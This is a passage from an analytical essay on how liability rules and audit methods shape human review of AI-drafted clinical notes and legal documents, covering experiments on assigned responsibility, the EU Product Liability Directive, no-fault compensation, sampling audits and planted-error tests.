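| She believes errors are a third as common as they are | 3.4 | 49% |
| Errors take three times as long to find | 10.1 | 49% |
| She has only 3.3 minutes | 3.3 | 48% |

She misses about half the errors in each of the last four rows, so an auditor could not tell why she missed them from the count alone. Checking time helps somewhat to identify the cause, because it stays high when errors are hard to find. But a reviewer who doesn't fear an error looks almost the same as one who wrongly believes it is rare, and automation bias or a lack of feedback could produce that belief.

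Lijo tested part of the model on an AI reviewer that compared figures in short briefs with company filings. When he told it that the drafter erred a tenth as often as it did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures. It then let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when he gave it the true rate. The cost of a missed error was the same in both conditions, so a false error rate was enough to make the software neglect checks, though people may respond less sharply.

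### Telling physicians that they are responsible

The closest causal test of responsibility is an online experiment from China, reported in Liu and Wu's *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (2026). Liu and Wu randomly assigned 105 licensed physicians to four groups and excluded nine who failed attention checks, leaving 24 in each group.

Every physician worked through the same ten cases, adapted from China's medical licensing examination. Two experts had rated half of them easy and half difficult. For each case, the physician gave a diagnosis and rated her confidence, then saw a diagnosis and explanation from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. She could revise her diagnosis if it differed from the model's; otherwise she went on to the next case.

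The groups differed in what Liu and Wu told them about responsibility. One group read that physicians bore full responsibility, and another that they shared it equally with the AI's developers. A third group saw reminders of accountability when the physician and the AI disagreed, which Liu and Wu call dynamic responsibility. The control group received no such instructions.

| Group | Share of final diagnoses correct | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
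|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.592 | 0.150 |
| Full responsibility | 0.596 | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 0.496 | 0.383 |
| Reminders at disagreement | 0.717 | 0.040 |

The right-hand column shows calibration, how well a physician's confidence matches her accuracy, and lower numbers are better. The values are too small to be averages of the error on each answer, since being 70% sure of a correct diagnosis already gives an error of 0.3. Each value is probably the difference between a physician's average confidence and her share of correct answers.

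Telling physicians that they bore full responsibility made almost no difference to accuracy, but with only 24 physicians per group, the true effect could be anything from a loss of nine percentage points to a gain of ten. The control group may also have felt fully responsible already, as doctors usually are. In that case, the instruction changed nothing, and the experiment could not show what would happen if physicians felt less responsible than usual.

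The equal-responsibility group comes closer to testing that. Its calibration was clearly worse than the control group's. Its accuracy was about ten points lower, though chance could explain that difference (*P* = 0.07). Liu and Wu suggest that these physicians left part of the thinking to the AI because they shared responsibility, but they did not measure how responsible anyone felt. If they are right, reducing doctors' liability could make them less careful.

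The reminders had the clearest benefit. Physicians who received them made about 1.25 more correct diagnoses out of ten than the control group, but it is uncertain whether the reminders helped them catch the AI's errors. They also agreed with the AI and changed their diagnoses more often than the control group, so some of the improvement may have come from accepting good advice. Liu and Wu do not report how accurate GPT-5.2 was on its own. The equal-responsibility group changed its diagnoses about as often as the reminder group but got far fewer right, which suggests that the reminders affected which advice physicians accepted as well as how much.

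The experiment also had no group that received a neutral prompt at each disagreement, such as "please look at this case again". Such a prompt might have worked just as well as the reminders about responsibility. Liu and Wu acknowledge that the effect could fade as physicians get used to the reminders.

The case ended when the physician's answer matched the AI's, so nobody reconsidered a mistake that both had made. This is a serious gap for AI-drafted notes, because if a doctor has forgotten the repeat X-ray and the draft also leaves it out, no reminder would appear.

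The study's registration also raises some doubts. Liu and Wu recorded their plan on a public platform before collecting data, but entered the study in a clinical trial registry only afterwards. The journal made an exception to its rules because it judged the risk of bias to be low, but it warned readers to treat claims about the main outcomes carefully. The earlier plan makes the late registration less worrying than usual.

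Liu and Wu changed what they told physicians about responsibility, but no patient, court or regulator could hold anyone to it. This is the experiment's main limitation as evidence about liability. Mock jurors have shown how they would judge a doctor who overrules an AI, but the physicians in this experiment faced no such judgment. The experiment also recorded only whether diagnoses were right or wrong, so it cannot show whether responsibility shifts attention from diffuse failures to errors that could lead to lawsuits.

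Two experiments outside medicine also found that assigned responsibility had little effect. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer and colleagues, 2023), people chose between job candidates with the help of an AI recommendation. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* reports that emphasising their responsibility for the final decision didn't help, but showing several ratings for each candidate instead of a single score did. People who checked the AI's recommendation less thoroughly made worse decisions.

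In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in a flight simulator in the 1990s. Making pilots accountable for their performance did not significantly change it, but pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, so the feeling may not have caused the checking. Both studies suggest that a written statement of responsibility does little to make a person feel responsible, though a real lawsuit might well do more.

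### An experiment that could settle it

A better experiment would change what reviewers stand to lose and keep everything else the same. Researchers could ask physicians to check AI-drafted documents against the original records, and randomly choose half of them to face claims over errors they miss. Since a real malpractice suit is out of the question, a lawyer could present each claim to a panel. The physician would have to answer it in person, and the panel could deduct damages from her fee. Both groups should sign their work, since people may check more carefully merely because they can be identified.

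The researchers would plant two kinds of error, perhaps a wrong dose in one patient's treatment plan and a wrong interval between check-ups in a letter to 10,000 patients. Each is a single incorrect number that contradicts the record beside it, so reviewers should find them about equally easy to spot. A trial run without claims could confirm this.

The harm can be equal too. If the wrong dose has a 10% chance of putting the patient in hospital for ten days, it causes one hospital day on average. The letter also causes one hospital day on average if it gives each of the 10,000 patients a one in 10,000 chance of spending a day in hospital. Only the patient with the wrong dose could realistically bring a claim.

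All the physicians would learn how common each error was, so that different beliefs about this could not explain the results. Half of each group would work under a time limit. Software would record which documents each physician opened and for how long, because the argument against liability-driven review is about where reviewers direct their attention as well as which errors remain.

If fear misdirects attention, physicians who face claims should spend less time on the letters than physicians who don't, and miss more of the errors in them. If they catch more errors of both kinds, fear makes them more careful in general. If they catch more wrong doses without neglecting the letters, liability fails to prevent diffuse failures but doesn't cause them. If they review the letters less well only under the time limit, giving reviewers more time could solve the problem without changing the law.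 If the threat of claims makes no difference, the other explanations become much more plausible, provided the physicians took the threat seriously.

The experiment would need far more people than Liu and Wu had. Suppose physicians without claims catch half of the errors in the letters, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 40%. If each physician sees eight errors and some physicians are moderately better than others at finding them, the experiment needs roughly 80 physicians in each of the four groups.

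Simulated claims may still frighten doctors less than real ones. To study doctors who face real legal consequences, researchers could look at places where a new law or insurance policy changes who is liable for AI drafts, and check notes signed before and after the change against recordings of the visits. They could not plant errors in real patients' records, so they would have to rely on the software's own mistakes.

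## Changing who is liable and for what

Lawmakers have begun to change who pays for AI errors before any experiment has established why reviewers miss them. From 9 December 2026, a European directive makes developers liable for injuries caused by defective software, even if nobody was careless. Other reforms would protect reviewers who follow a set procedure, make hospitals pay in their place, or handle compensation outside the courts.

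Making someone else liable does not by itself change what people check. In the example of 10,000 drafts, the reviewer who minimised claims neglected omissions because they led to few claims relative to the harm they caused. A hospital that paid those claims and cared only about their cost would want her to divide her time in the same way. A reform would change this only if it made omissions cost the liable party more relative to fabrications, or shifted liability to someone with other reasons to prevent omissions.

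### Protection for following a review standard

A safe harbour protects a professional who follows a specified procedure from liability. For AI-drafted notes, the procedure might require a doctor to write down her plan before she opens the draft and then compare the two. The doctor would no longer have to guess what a court expects, and the procedure could make her look for omissions that would seldom get her sued. Even a crude standard could help, since in the example, splitting effort equally left about half as much harm as allocating it to minimise claims.

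Safe harbours have had little effect on malpractice claims. In the 1990s, Maine let doctors in four specialties defend themselves by showing that they had followed official guidelines, but hardly anyone used the defence. Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2014) reviewed 266 claims from Oregon and estimated that a safe harbour would have changed the outcome in the doctor's favour in only about 1% of them.

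A standard for AI review might matter more, because it would apply to every draft and there is little customary practice yet. Frakes and Jena found that care improved where states raised the legal standard, which is encouraging, but those doctors risked losing a lawsuit if they fell short. Maine's guidelines could only help the doctor, since patients could not use them as proof of negligence. A doctor who ignored a standard of that kind would be no worse off than before.

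A fixed standard can also become a checklist. Suppose the procedure covers allergies, medication and follow-up, and a software update makes the scribe attribute a wife's symptoms to her husband. The doctor could complete every step, miss the error and still have legal protection. Somebody would have to revise the procedure as the tools change, and a person who sees errors from only one clinic would often not know what to add.

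The same could happen to written reasons. In *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice*, Madeira, Águas and colleagues (2026) want psychiatrists to record why they followed or overrode an AI output in high-stakes decisions, such as whether to detain or discharge a patient. A psychiatrist who has to write down her reason may think harder about it, or may paste in the sentence she used last time. Madeira and colleagues list the documentation burden among the effects researchers should measure.

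### Making the hospital or firm pay

Under enterprise liability, the organisation pays for errors made in its name, and in the strict version patients cannot sue the staff. NHS patients already claim mostly against the trust. American hospitals pay for their employees' negligence, but many hospital doctors are independent contractors, which makes it harder to hold the hospital liable for their errors.

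The case for this reform is that the organisation controls the conditions of review. In *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025) imagine a clinic that buys software reported to outperform doctors. The clinic reduces its doctors to checking the output and gives them more patients, because checking takes less time than a full assessment. Most would probably end up accepting whatever the software suggested. A doctor held liable for the software's mistakes would then be what Elish and Hwang call a "liability sponge", someone who absorbs blame that belongs partly to the designers of the machine or workflow. If the clinic had to pay instead, it would have to weigh the cost of those mistakes against the income from the extra patients.

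A large organisation can also see patterns that a single doctor cannot. At the rates in the example, a doctor who signs 10,000 drafts can expect 0.15 claims over omissions, so she will probably never see one. A hospital group that signs a million drafts can expect 15. But it can expect 100 claims over fabrications, so if it looks only at claims, it will still tell its doctors to concentrate on fabrications. Organisations can practise defensively too. Paul Fenn and colleagues (2007) found that English hospitals used more diagnostic imaging when they expected to bear more of the cost of each claim.

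A public health service has a further reason to care about omissions. If an omitted X-ray delays a cancer diagnosis, the NHS pays for the more difficult treatment whether or not the patient sues. A private clinic that charges by the visit does not pay for that treatment and may even earn money from it.

Doctors might become less careful if the hospital paid all the damages. In Liu and Wu's study, physicians were worse at judging their own accuracy when they believed they shared responsibility with the AI's developers. Childbirth care tended to improve in American states that made it harder to shift damages to other defendants. A hospital can discipline careless staff, but only if it notices the carelessness.

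Hospitals might also turn down useful software if a legislature moved liability to them only for AI-assisted care. Suppose a hospital pays for 50 of its 100 injuries each year, and its doctors' insurers pay for the rest. A new tool would cut the total to 60, but the hospital would have to pay for all of them. The hospital would save money by refusing the tool, and 40 more patients would be injured each year.

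Not every hospital can judge the products it buys, either. In *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital*, a case about jaw implants, a New Mexico appeals court hesitated to require hospitals to do their own investigations of device safety. It pointed out that a hospital has far less data than the federal regulator and could draw the wrong conclusions from what it has.

### Making the developer pay

The developer is better placed to see errors across many hospitals. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and expressly includes software. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, a date corrected in May 2026 from 9 December. Products already on the market stay under the old rules, so the directive does not affect most of the scribes that clinics now use.

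EU countries had until 9 December to pass laws implementing the Product Liability Directive, and several were late. Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer, according to a survey by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The German parliament passed its law in October (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Austria and Bulgaria still had only drafts in late November, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026). The directive does not change English law.

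A patient in an EU country must still prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but does not have to show that the developer was careless. This applies whether the software runs on the hospital's computers or in the cloud. If the patient makes a plausible case, the court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and it presumes a defect if the developer refuses. The court can also presume a defect, causation or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the claim is likely. The developer may rebut these presumptions, but they weaken the advantage that Michelle Mello expected opaque tools to have in court.

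The developer cannot reduce what it owes the patient by pointing out that a third party, such as the doctor who approved the output, also made a mistake. The European Union states in the recitals, the explanatory text that precedes the articles, that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe and that foreseeable use includes lapses of concentration. A court could therefore hold a developer liable even if its manual told doctors to read every note and a tired doctor did not.

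Developers would then have more reason to prevent errors that reviewers are known to miss, but reviewers might check less. In the model by Wei and colleagues, if the developer's share of the loss rose from half to nine tenths, a doctor would be safer following the tool whenever it was right more than one time in eleven, instead of one in three. The directive does not go that far, because the doctor remains liable for her own negligence and national law may let the developer recover part of the money from her hospital. Developers can also use contracts to pass the cost on to hospitals, but these contracts cannot limit what the patient receives.

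Causation is likely to remain difficult to prove. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) warns that proof may be hard when software only prompted a person to make the harmful decision. Nearly all AI drafts that professionals sign fall into this category.

The directive also covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological injury, and damage to property or to data that nobody uses professionally. A client who loses a case because of a missing precedent suffers a purely financial loss, so he gets nothing from the developer under these rules. The same applies to someone wrongly turned down by a benefits system or discriminated against by software, unless the mistake also injures them. The directive does not cover a corrupted medical record either, because doctors use it for work.

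In the example of the risk score that read slightly low, fifty patients had heart attacks, ten of them because of the error. A court might not regard so small an error as a defect. If it did, it would presume that the defect caused any injury typical of it, and all fifty patients could benefit from that presumption. The developer would reply that each patient had an 80% chance of having the heart attack anyway. If the court accepted this, no patient would be compensated. If it did not, the developer would pay for all fifty heart attacks, although its score caused only ten. The patients could share the cost of suing through a collective action, but in Austria, for example, such an action needs at least 50 consumers, so all of them would have to join.

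Madeira and colleagues point out that product liability does not cover a hospital that introduces sound software badly, for instance without training its staff or testing the tool on its own patients. The European Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while a leading centre-right member argued that the AI Act was enough.

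### Compensation without proof of fault

New Zealand and Sweden compensate injured patients without requiring them to prove negligence. In New Zealand, a public fund pays for injuries that treatment causes, and patients it covers cannot sue for compensation. Sweden's patient insurance pays if an experienced specialist could have avoided the injury. Swedish patients may still sue, but few do.

These schemes remove or weaken three of the five conditions that make an error litigable. A small loss can be worth claiming because the patient does not need a lawsuit. The patient also does not have to prove that anyone was careless, and nobody has to trace the error to a particular reviewer. A claim still requires an identifiable patient whose injury probably resulted from the treatment. The schemes would therefore make it easier for the patient with the missing X-ray to get compensation, but not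 for the fifty heart attack patients.

No-fault compensation largely removes the threat of damages for the reviewer, but she can still face complaints and discipline. In New Zealand, a separate commissioner investigates complaints about care. Complaints, like sanctions, may well follow false statements more than omissions, so no-fault compensation could make a reviewer less afraid but still leave her more worried about false statements than omissions. Its main advantage for review is that one body receives claims from the whole country and can notice when the same product keeps appearing in them.

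New Zealand's hospitals show no clear sign of having become more dangerous because patients could not sue. Peter Davis and colleagues (2002) found adverse events in 12.9% of admissions there, and Charles Vincent and colleagues (2001) found them in 10.8% of admissions to two London hospitals. The comparison is rough because the researchers judged different records in different health systems, and it could easily hide a moderate effect in either direction. Patients who could have won a lawsuit may also receive much less under New Zealand's system, because its fund generally replaces 80% of lost earnings and pays little for pain and suffering.

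### Admitting errors early

Some hospitals investigate injuries themselves, tell the patient what went wrong and offer compensation before anyone sues. The University of Michigan's health system began doing this in 2001. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) compared its records before and after the programme was fully running. New claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient visits and admissions, and lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75. The typical time to resolve a claim fell from 1.36 years to 0.95, and the cost of compensating patients fell by about 59%.

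The study had no comparison group, and claims were declining elsewhere in Michigan in the later years. The Michigan health system also employs its doctors and insures itself, which makes it easier to accept responsibility on their behalf. A later study, also led by Kachalia (2018), compared four Massachusetts hospitals that had such programmes with similar hospitals that did not. Trends in new claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the four, most other outcomes did not clearly change, and none of the four did worse. The programmes therefore seem affordable, but Michigan's large savings may not be typical.

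Early disclosure could do more than the other reforms to change what reviewers look for, because hospitals would pay for some injuries that patients never claim for. In the example of 10,000 drafts, one omission in forty caused a negligent injury, and only 2% of those patients claimed. If the hospital found and paid for 40% of these injuries itself, 1% of omissions would lead to a payment. At that rate, a reviewer trying to minimise claims would divide her time the same way as one trying to minimise harm.

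A hospital would struggle to find 40%. These programmes usually start when somebody reports that a patient was harmed, and a tumour that grows for three years after an omitted X-ray may never be reported. The hospital also decides how much to offer. Michigan could have saved on compensation partly because patients settled for too little, but the saving could equally come from fewer injuries or quicker settlements, and the study cannot separate these.

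### Telling courts how often the AI is wrong

A court could require evidence of a tool's error rate whenever a lawyer accuses a doctor of ignoring the tool. Mock jurors in the brain bleed case were more lenient when they heard the tool's error rate. The rule might therefore let radiologists overrule a false alarm with less fear of liability, though much depends on which error rate jurors hear.

In an example from *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, 1% of the women tested have cancer. The mammogram finds 90% of the cancers but also flags 9% of the healthy women, so about nine in ten alarms are false. Jurors who hear only the 90% figure may think a doctor who dismissed an alarm ignored a near-certain warning. They need to know how often an alarm is right for patients like the one in the case.

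The developer's own figures may not be enough to answer that question. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* summarizes an example from the law professor W. Nicholson Price II. An algorithm detected pneumonia well at the hospital where it was developed but failed at others, because it had learned features of that hospital's surroundings. Hospitals would need to measure their own error rates, but doing so also creates evidence against them.

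The *Medical Law Review* article suggests a partial answer, arguing that an AI system's opacity should not improve a defendant's position. English courts can already draw an adverse inference when a party fails to keep or disclose information it controlled. If courts applied this approach consistently, a hospital could no longer count on reducing its legal risk by not knowing how often its software failed.

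### When the machine outperforms the doctor

Michael Froomkin and colleagues have predicted that malpractice law will eventually require doctors in some fields to use diagnostic machines shown to outperform them. The *Medical Law Review* article replies that declining to defer to such a machine is not automatically negligent, because its better average performance proves little about one decision. The machine may be less accurate than the particular doctor using it, and it may do worse for patients who were rare in its training data.

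On this view, a doctor should have to follow or at least engage with an AI recommendation only if three conditions are met. A regulator must have approved the tool. A body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidance in England, must have endorsed it for that use. The doctor must also be able to understand in clinical terms why it made the recommendation. She would then need a reason to depart from the recommendation. A patient falling outside the group the tool was designed for would be a sufficient reason, but general unease would not.

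This proposal would make it safer to overrule an untested alarm and riskier to ignore a well-tested one, which is roughly what patients need. The explanation requirement is more doubtful. If an opaque tool finds 95 of 100 cancers and a doctor finds 85, a rule that lets her disregard the tool because she cannot understand it could delay diagnosis for ten patients. Explanations may not help her much either. Giorgetti and colleagues note that explanations of opaque models are only approximations and sometimes mislead.

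Price doubts that the law should depend so heavily on individual clinicians. He argues that most have neither the time nor the expertise to evaluate medical AI, and that they often fail to spot flawed models even with tools meant to expose the flaws. While clinicians remain involved, he wants regulators and hospitals to give them clear and limited tasks, with training and support. In the longer term, regulators would test whether a system works safely with very little clinical oversight, and experts would check random samples of its output once it is in use.

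At least one developer, Digital Diagnostics, has accepted the corresponding liability. It carries malpractice insurance for its software, which detects diabetic eye disease, and takes responsibility for injuries the software causes. This suits a narrow task with a clear answer. Clinical notes are different because the doctor may know something that the software does not. If she wanted a repeat X-ray but never mentioned it aloud, no test of an AI scribe can reveal that. Price also acknowledges that smaller hospitals may lack the staff to test software locally. Those hospitals would then rely on their clinicians again.

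### Less liability and less care

The main objection to reform is that people who have less to fear will take less care and injured patients will receive less money. Zabinski and Black found that preventable injuries rose after five states capped damages, which makes the first worry hard to dismiss. The objection applies much more strongly to reforms that reduce liability, but most reforms move liability or add to it.

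| Reform | Who pays for an injury | What the payer can see | Total liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour | Nobody, if the reviewer followed the standard | – | Falls |
| Enterprise liability | Hospital or firm | Errors across its own staff | Moves |
| Developer liability | Developer, as well as anyone who was negligent | Errors across all its customers, if they report them | Rises |
| No-fault compensation | Public fund or insurer | Claims from the whole country | Moves, with more but often smaller payments |
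| Early disclosure | Hospital | Injuries that it looks for | Could rise or fall |
| Evidence of error rates | Same as before | Same as before | Depends on the rates |

A safe harbour is the only one of these changes that simply removes liability, and it leaves an injured patient with nobody to claim against if no one else is responsible. A legislature could avoid this by protecting the reviewer but not the hospital. A doctor who followed the standard would be protected, the patient could still claim against the hospital for an error the review missed, and the hospital would have a reason to improve the standard. No country has tested this combination on AI review, and the hospital could still write the standard mainly to prevent claims.

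Whichever party is liable can ignore harm that nobody claims for. At the rate in the example, a developer whose risk score covered a million patients could work out from its own data that the score had caused about a hundred heart attacks. The European directive would not require the developer to pay for any of them until a patient sued.

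## Organising review around measured harm

Hospitals, law firms and benefits offices are legally free to look for harm that nobody sues over. They can measure what their reviewers miss and change the reviewers' instructions accordingly. The reviewers would face the same liability as before, but they would know which errors hurt people.

### Dividing checking time by harm

The organisation starts by listing the ways its drafts fail. It then estimates how often each failure happens, how much harm it does and how likely a reviewer is to catch it. According to Stanford HAI, Michelle Mello recommends a similar approach for whole tools, with the closest monitoring for the riskiest.

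The value of a check is the harm it prevents per hour:

(number of failures × harm of each × share caught) ÷ hours of checking.

The table applies this to 1,000 AI-drafted clinic notes, with invented figures.

| Check | Failures per 1,000 notes | Harm of each | Share caught | Seconds per note | Harm prevented per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare doses with the patient's record | 2 | 50 | 90% | 15 | 22 |
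| Recall the follow-up plan, then look for it | 30 | 4 | 60% | 30 | 9 |
| Look for examinations that never happened | 4 | 5 | 90% | 15 | 4 |
| Rewrite vague sentences | 200 | 0.1 | 80% | 60 | 1 |

A doctor with a minute per note should make the first three checks. If she has only 45 seconds, she should skip the check for invented examinations. A doctor who feared complaints might skip the check of the follow-up plan instead, and would then prevent 108 units of harm per 1,000 notes rather than 162.

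The share caught should include only failures that nobody else would have corrected in time. If a pharmacist already stops half of the wrong doses, the dose check is worth half as much. The table also treats each check as either done fully or not at all. In practice, each extra minute spent on a check adds less than the one before, so the doctor should divide her time between checks, as in the example of 10,000 drafts.

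Vague sentences are common, but rewriting them one at a time is a poor use of a doctor's time, and changing the scribe's template might fix most of them at once. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) proposes ranking AI outputs for review by how likely they are to be wrong, whether a reviewer could fix the error, how much the error matters and how much effort the review takes. In a test that allowed review of a fifth of the outputs, this ranking and one based on risk alone were nearly tied on one measure. The fuller ranking did better on another, but that result depends on the benchmark's assumptions about which errors reviewers can fix.

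The harm scores are the least reliable numbers in any such table. When Fox and colleagues had two AI models grade the importance of the same clinical details, the models agreed barely more often than chance (a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Two models using a written rubric reached 0.66, though this was a different pair grading different details. Two clinicians who applied the rubric to separate samples matched the existing grade in 25 of 32 cases and were never more than one grade away.

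Changing a single score by one grade can still change the ranking. In the table, the search for invented examinations would rank above the follow-up check if a missing plan did less than 2 units of harm instead of 4. The organisation should therefore move each score up and down a grade and check whether its decision changes. Reviewers should not grade the errors they catch themselves if their bonus or reputation depends on the total, because they would have a reason to grade every error as severe.

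### Repeating the task without the draft

A reviewer can only guess how many omissions she misses. To count them, the organisation needs someone who has not seen the draft:

1. Draw a random sample of finished tasks.
2. Ask a second professional to do each task from the original material, such as a recording of the consultation, without seeing the AI draft.
3. Ask a third person to compare her version with the AI draft and with the version the reviewer signed, without knowing which is which.
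4. Count the omissions in the draft and the omissions that remained after review.
5. Correct any record that could still hurt someone.

Scoring both the draft and the signed version shows whether the tool or the reviewers have become worse. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) designs an audit of this kind for a firm of employment lawyers. Before the AI drafts anything, two lawyers independently list the authorities each research memo must cite. Other people then score the memos from 200 files for each of two kinds of question, both before and after review. The firm will accept the tool for a kind of question only if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the reviewed memos have a serious defect.

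In Reynolds's hypothetical results, one of 200 reviewed memos about termination clauses is defective. This puts the upper limit on the defect rate at 2.35%, so the tool passes for those memos. It fails for memos about notice periods, where 18 of 200 are defective. A firm that pooled the two sets would have found a defect rate of just under 5% and might have banned the tool for both.

Without the list of authorities, a firm can measure the wrong thing very accurately. Reynolds imagines lawyers who catch 99% of fabricated citations but never look for missing cases, while the tool leaves a controlling case out of a fifth of its memos.

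The second professional makes mistakes too. Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections against the consultation transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the two collections averaged 10.7 and 7.1 per note. An auditor should therefore list the facts in the recording instead of writing a note as she would in clinic. The audit should also include some notes written without AI. In a software vendor's comparison cited by Fox and colleagues, 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes contained an invented statement.

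Two auditors working separately can estimate how many omissions both have missed. If one finds 30 omissions, the other finds 24, and 20 are the same, the total is probably about 30 × 24 ÷ 20 = 36, of which they have found 34. This estimate is too low if some omissions are hard for everyone to notice.

A random sample can estimate how often one tool leaves out a controlling case in one kind of brief, provided that the auditors agree on what counts as controlling. Williams objects that statistical methods do not apply to AI-written documents, because each is unique and a judgement about one does not carry over to the next. He is right that an audit cannot show that a particular brief is sound, but hospitals measure infection rates even though patients are unique too. His objection is stronger when the tool, the type of work or the staff change, because the old rate may no longer hold. Mello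 advises hospitals to record which version of the software they use, which at least lets them see when the tool has changed.

### How large the audit has to be

Suppose a clinic thinks that about 3% of its 10,000 notes lack a follow-up plan and wants to know the rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. The number of tasks to repeat is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *E*²,

where *p* is the expected rate and *E* the margin of error. With *p* = 0.03 and *E* = 0.01, *n* is about 1,118. At 12 minutes each, that takes 224 hours.

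Reading all 10,000 drafts for two minutes each would take 333 hours. The extra reading would catch some errors, but the clinic still would not know how many omissions were left. Two minutes may also be too short, since O'Kane and colleagues report that clinicians in simulations needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI draft. The audit corrects only the notes it samples, but the clinic can use the results to decide how to spend its review time on the rest.

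The margin of error should depend on the decision. In the table of checks, looking for the follow-up plan beats looking for invented examinations as long as more than 1.5% of notes lack a plan. An audit of about 500 notes, which would take 99 hours, would give a range of roughly 1.5% to 4.5%, just enough to show which check is better. Shrinking the margin to half a percentage point would take 4,472 notes without changing what the doctors do. The formula also assumes that omissions are independent, so the clinic needs a larger sample if most come from a few doctors or one template.

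Few small practices can spare even 99 hours, but several that use the same scribe could share an audit. They should choose at least part of the sample at random. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a proposal for checking whether people still understand research done by AI, gives auditors wide discretion but recommends that some audits be random or spread evenly across departments, so that trends are meaningful. The rest of the sample can be notes that seem likely to have problems, such as those a doctor signed seconds after opening them.

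### Errors too rare for an audit

Random audits work badly for rare errors. If a fraction *p* of drafts contain a fabrication, the chance of finding none in *n* drafts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A clinic that checks 1,500 drafts and finds no fabrication can therefore conclude only that the rate is probably below 0.2%. A rate of 0.2% would still mean 20 fabrications in 10,000 drafts. To bring the limit down to one in 10,000, the clinic would need to check nearly 30,000 drafts and find no fabrication.

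If a rare error can kill someone, the organisation needs to check every draft. Software can do the first check by comparing each dose with the patient's record or looking up each citation, then pass anything suspicious to a person. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) describes using an automated confidence score to choose which outputs people review, so that the share of errors they never see stays within a set limit. One test used 7,040 chatbot responses, 30% of them unsafe. A clinic with a fabrication rate of 0.2% would have far fewer errors to use in setting the score threshold for review.

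Screening for omissions is possible but crude. The more sensitive of Fox and colleagues' two methods flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of the sound ones. If 300 of 10,000 notes had an omission, it would flag about 111 of them along with about 600 sound notes. Only one in six flagged notes would have an omission, but a doctor who checked all 711 would find five times as many omissions as one who checked 711 notes at random. The method may do worse outside the laboratory, since Fox and colleagues had to reset its threshold when they moved from their test notes to notes from commercial scribes.

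### Planting errors

Organisations can also measure what their reviewers catch by adding known errors to drafts. The errors must be realistic, and some drafts must be left without added errors to reveal false alarms. The system must remove any added errors the reviewer misses before the document reaches a patient or a court, so it is safer to use copies of closed files than live ones.

Researchers have planted errors in scientific papers to test AI reviewers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) makes four versions of each paper, one clean and three with errors of different types and severities, spread out so that no copy has an unnatural number. Litvak found that his first set of planted errors was too easy, and that good test errors required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. A hospital that only inserts false statements would not learn whether its reviewers notice omissions.

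If the organisation knows its detection rate, it can estimate how many errors it misses. In the benefits office that recorded 60 errors a month while its workload doubled, a manager who knew that staff caught only 30% of planted errors would put the real total at about 60 ÷ 0.3 = 200. This estimate is reliable only if planted errors are as hard to spot as natural ones. If staff caught 60% of planted errors but only 30% of natural ones, she would estimate 100 errors when there were really 200.

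Planted errors can also help reviewers find rare errors. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only one display out of ten. Adding 50 displays with a planted T, and showing students afterwards where it was, helped them find more of the other Ts without increasing false alarms.

The benefit was limited to the planted letter. When students searched for both T and O but only one of the two was ever planted, they got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking in a further experiment may explain this, as the plants drew students' eyes towards shapes like the planted letter but did not make them look at more of the display. The students were undergraduates searching for simple shapes, so the results may not apply to doctors checking notes. Still, a law firm that planted only fake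 citations might well train its lawyers to look for fake citations, and so end up with liability-driven review again.

Airports have the longest experience with this method. X-ray machines project images of guns and bombs onto the scans of passengers' bags, and many airports in the European Union retrain screeners who miss too many. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, studied an airport where screeners caught 88% of these images. Professional screeners judged that 34% of the images had visible flaws or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for items loose in a tray and 8% for bags. Screeners may therefore have caught some of the images because they looked fake.

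An individual reviewer's score is also very imprecise. A reviewer who catches ten of 20 planted omissions could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 28% to 72%. A department can use such results to find its weaknesses, but they are a poor basis for ranking its doctors or setting their pay.

### Outcomes and patterns across many drafts

A second person who repeats the task will still miss some failures, such as the loss of a follow-up plan that the doctor never mentioned aloud. The hospital can find these only by following patients, for instance by checking whether those with a persistent cough had a second X-ray within three months. A law firm can look for binding decisions that its opponents or the judge cited but its own briefs did not. A benefits office can track decisions that a tribunal overturned, though this leaves out people who never appeal.

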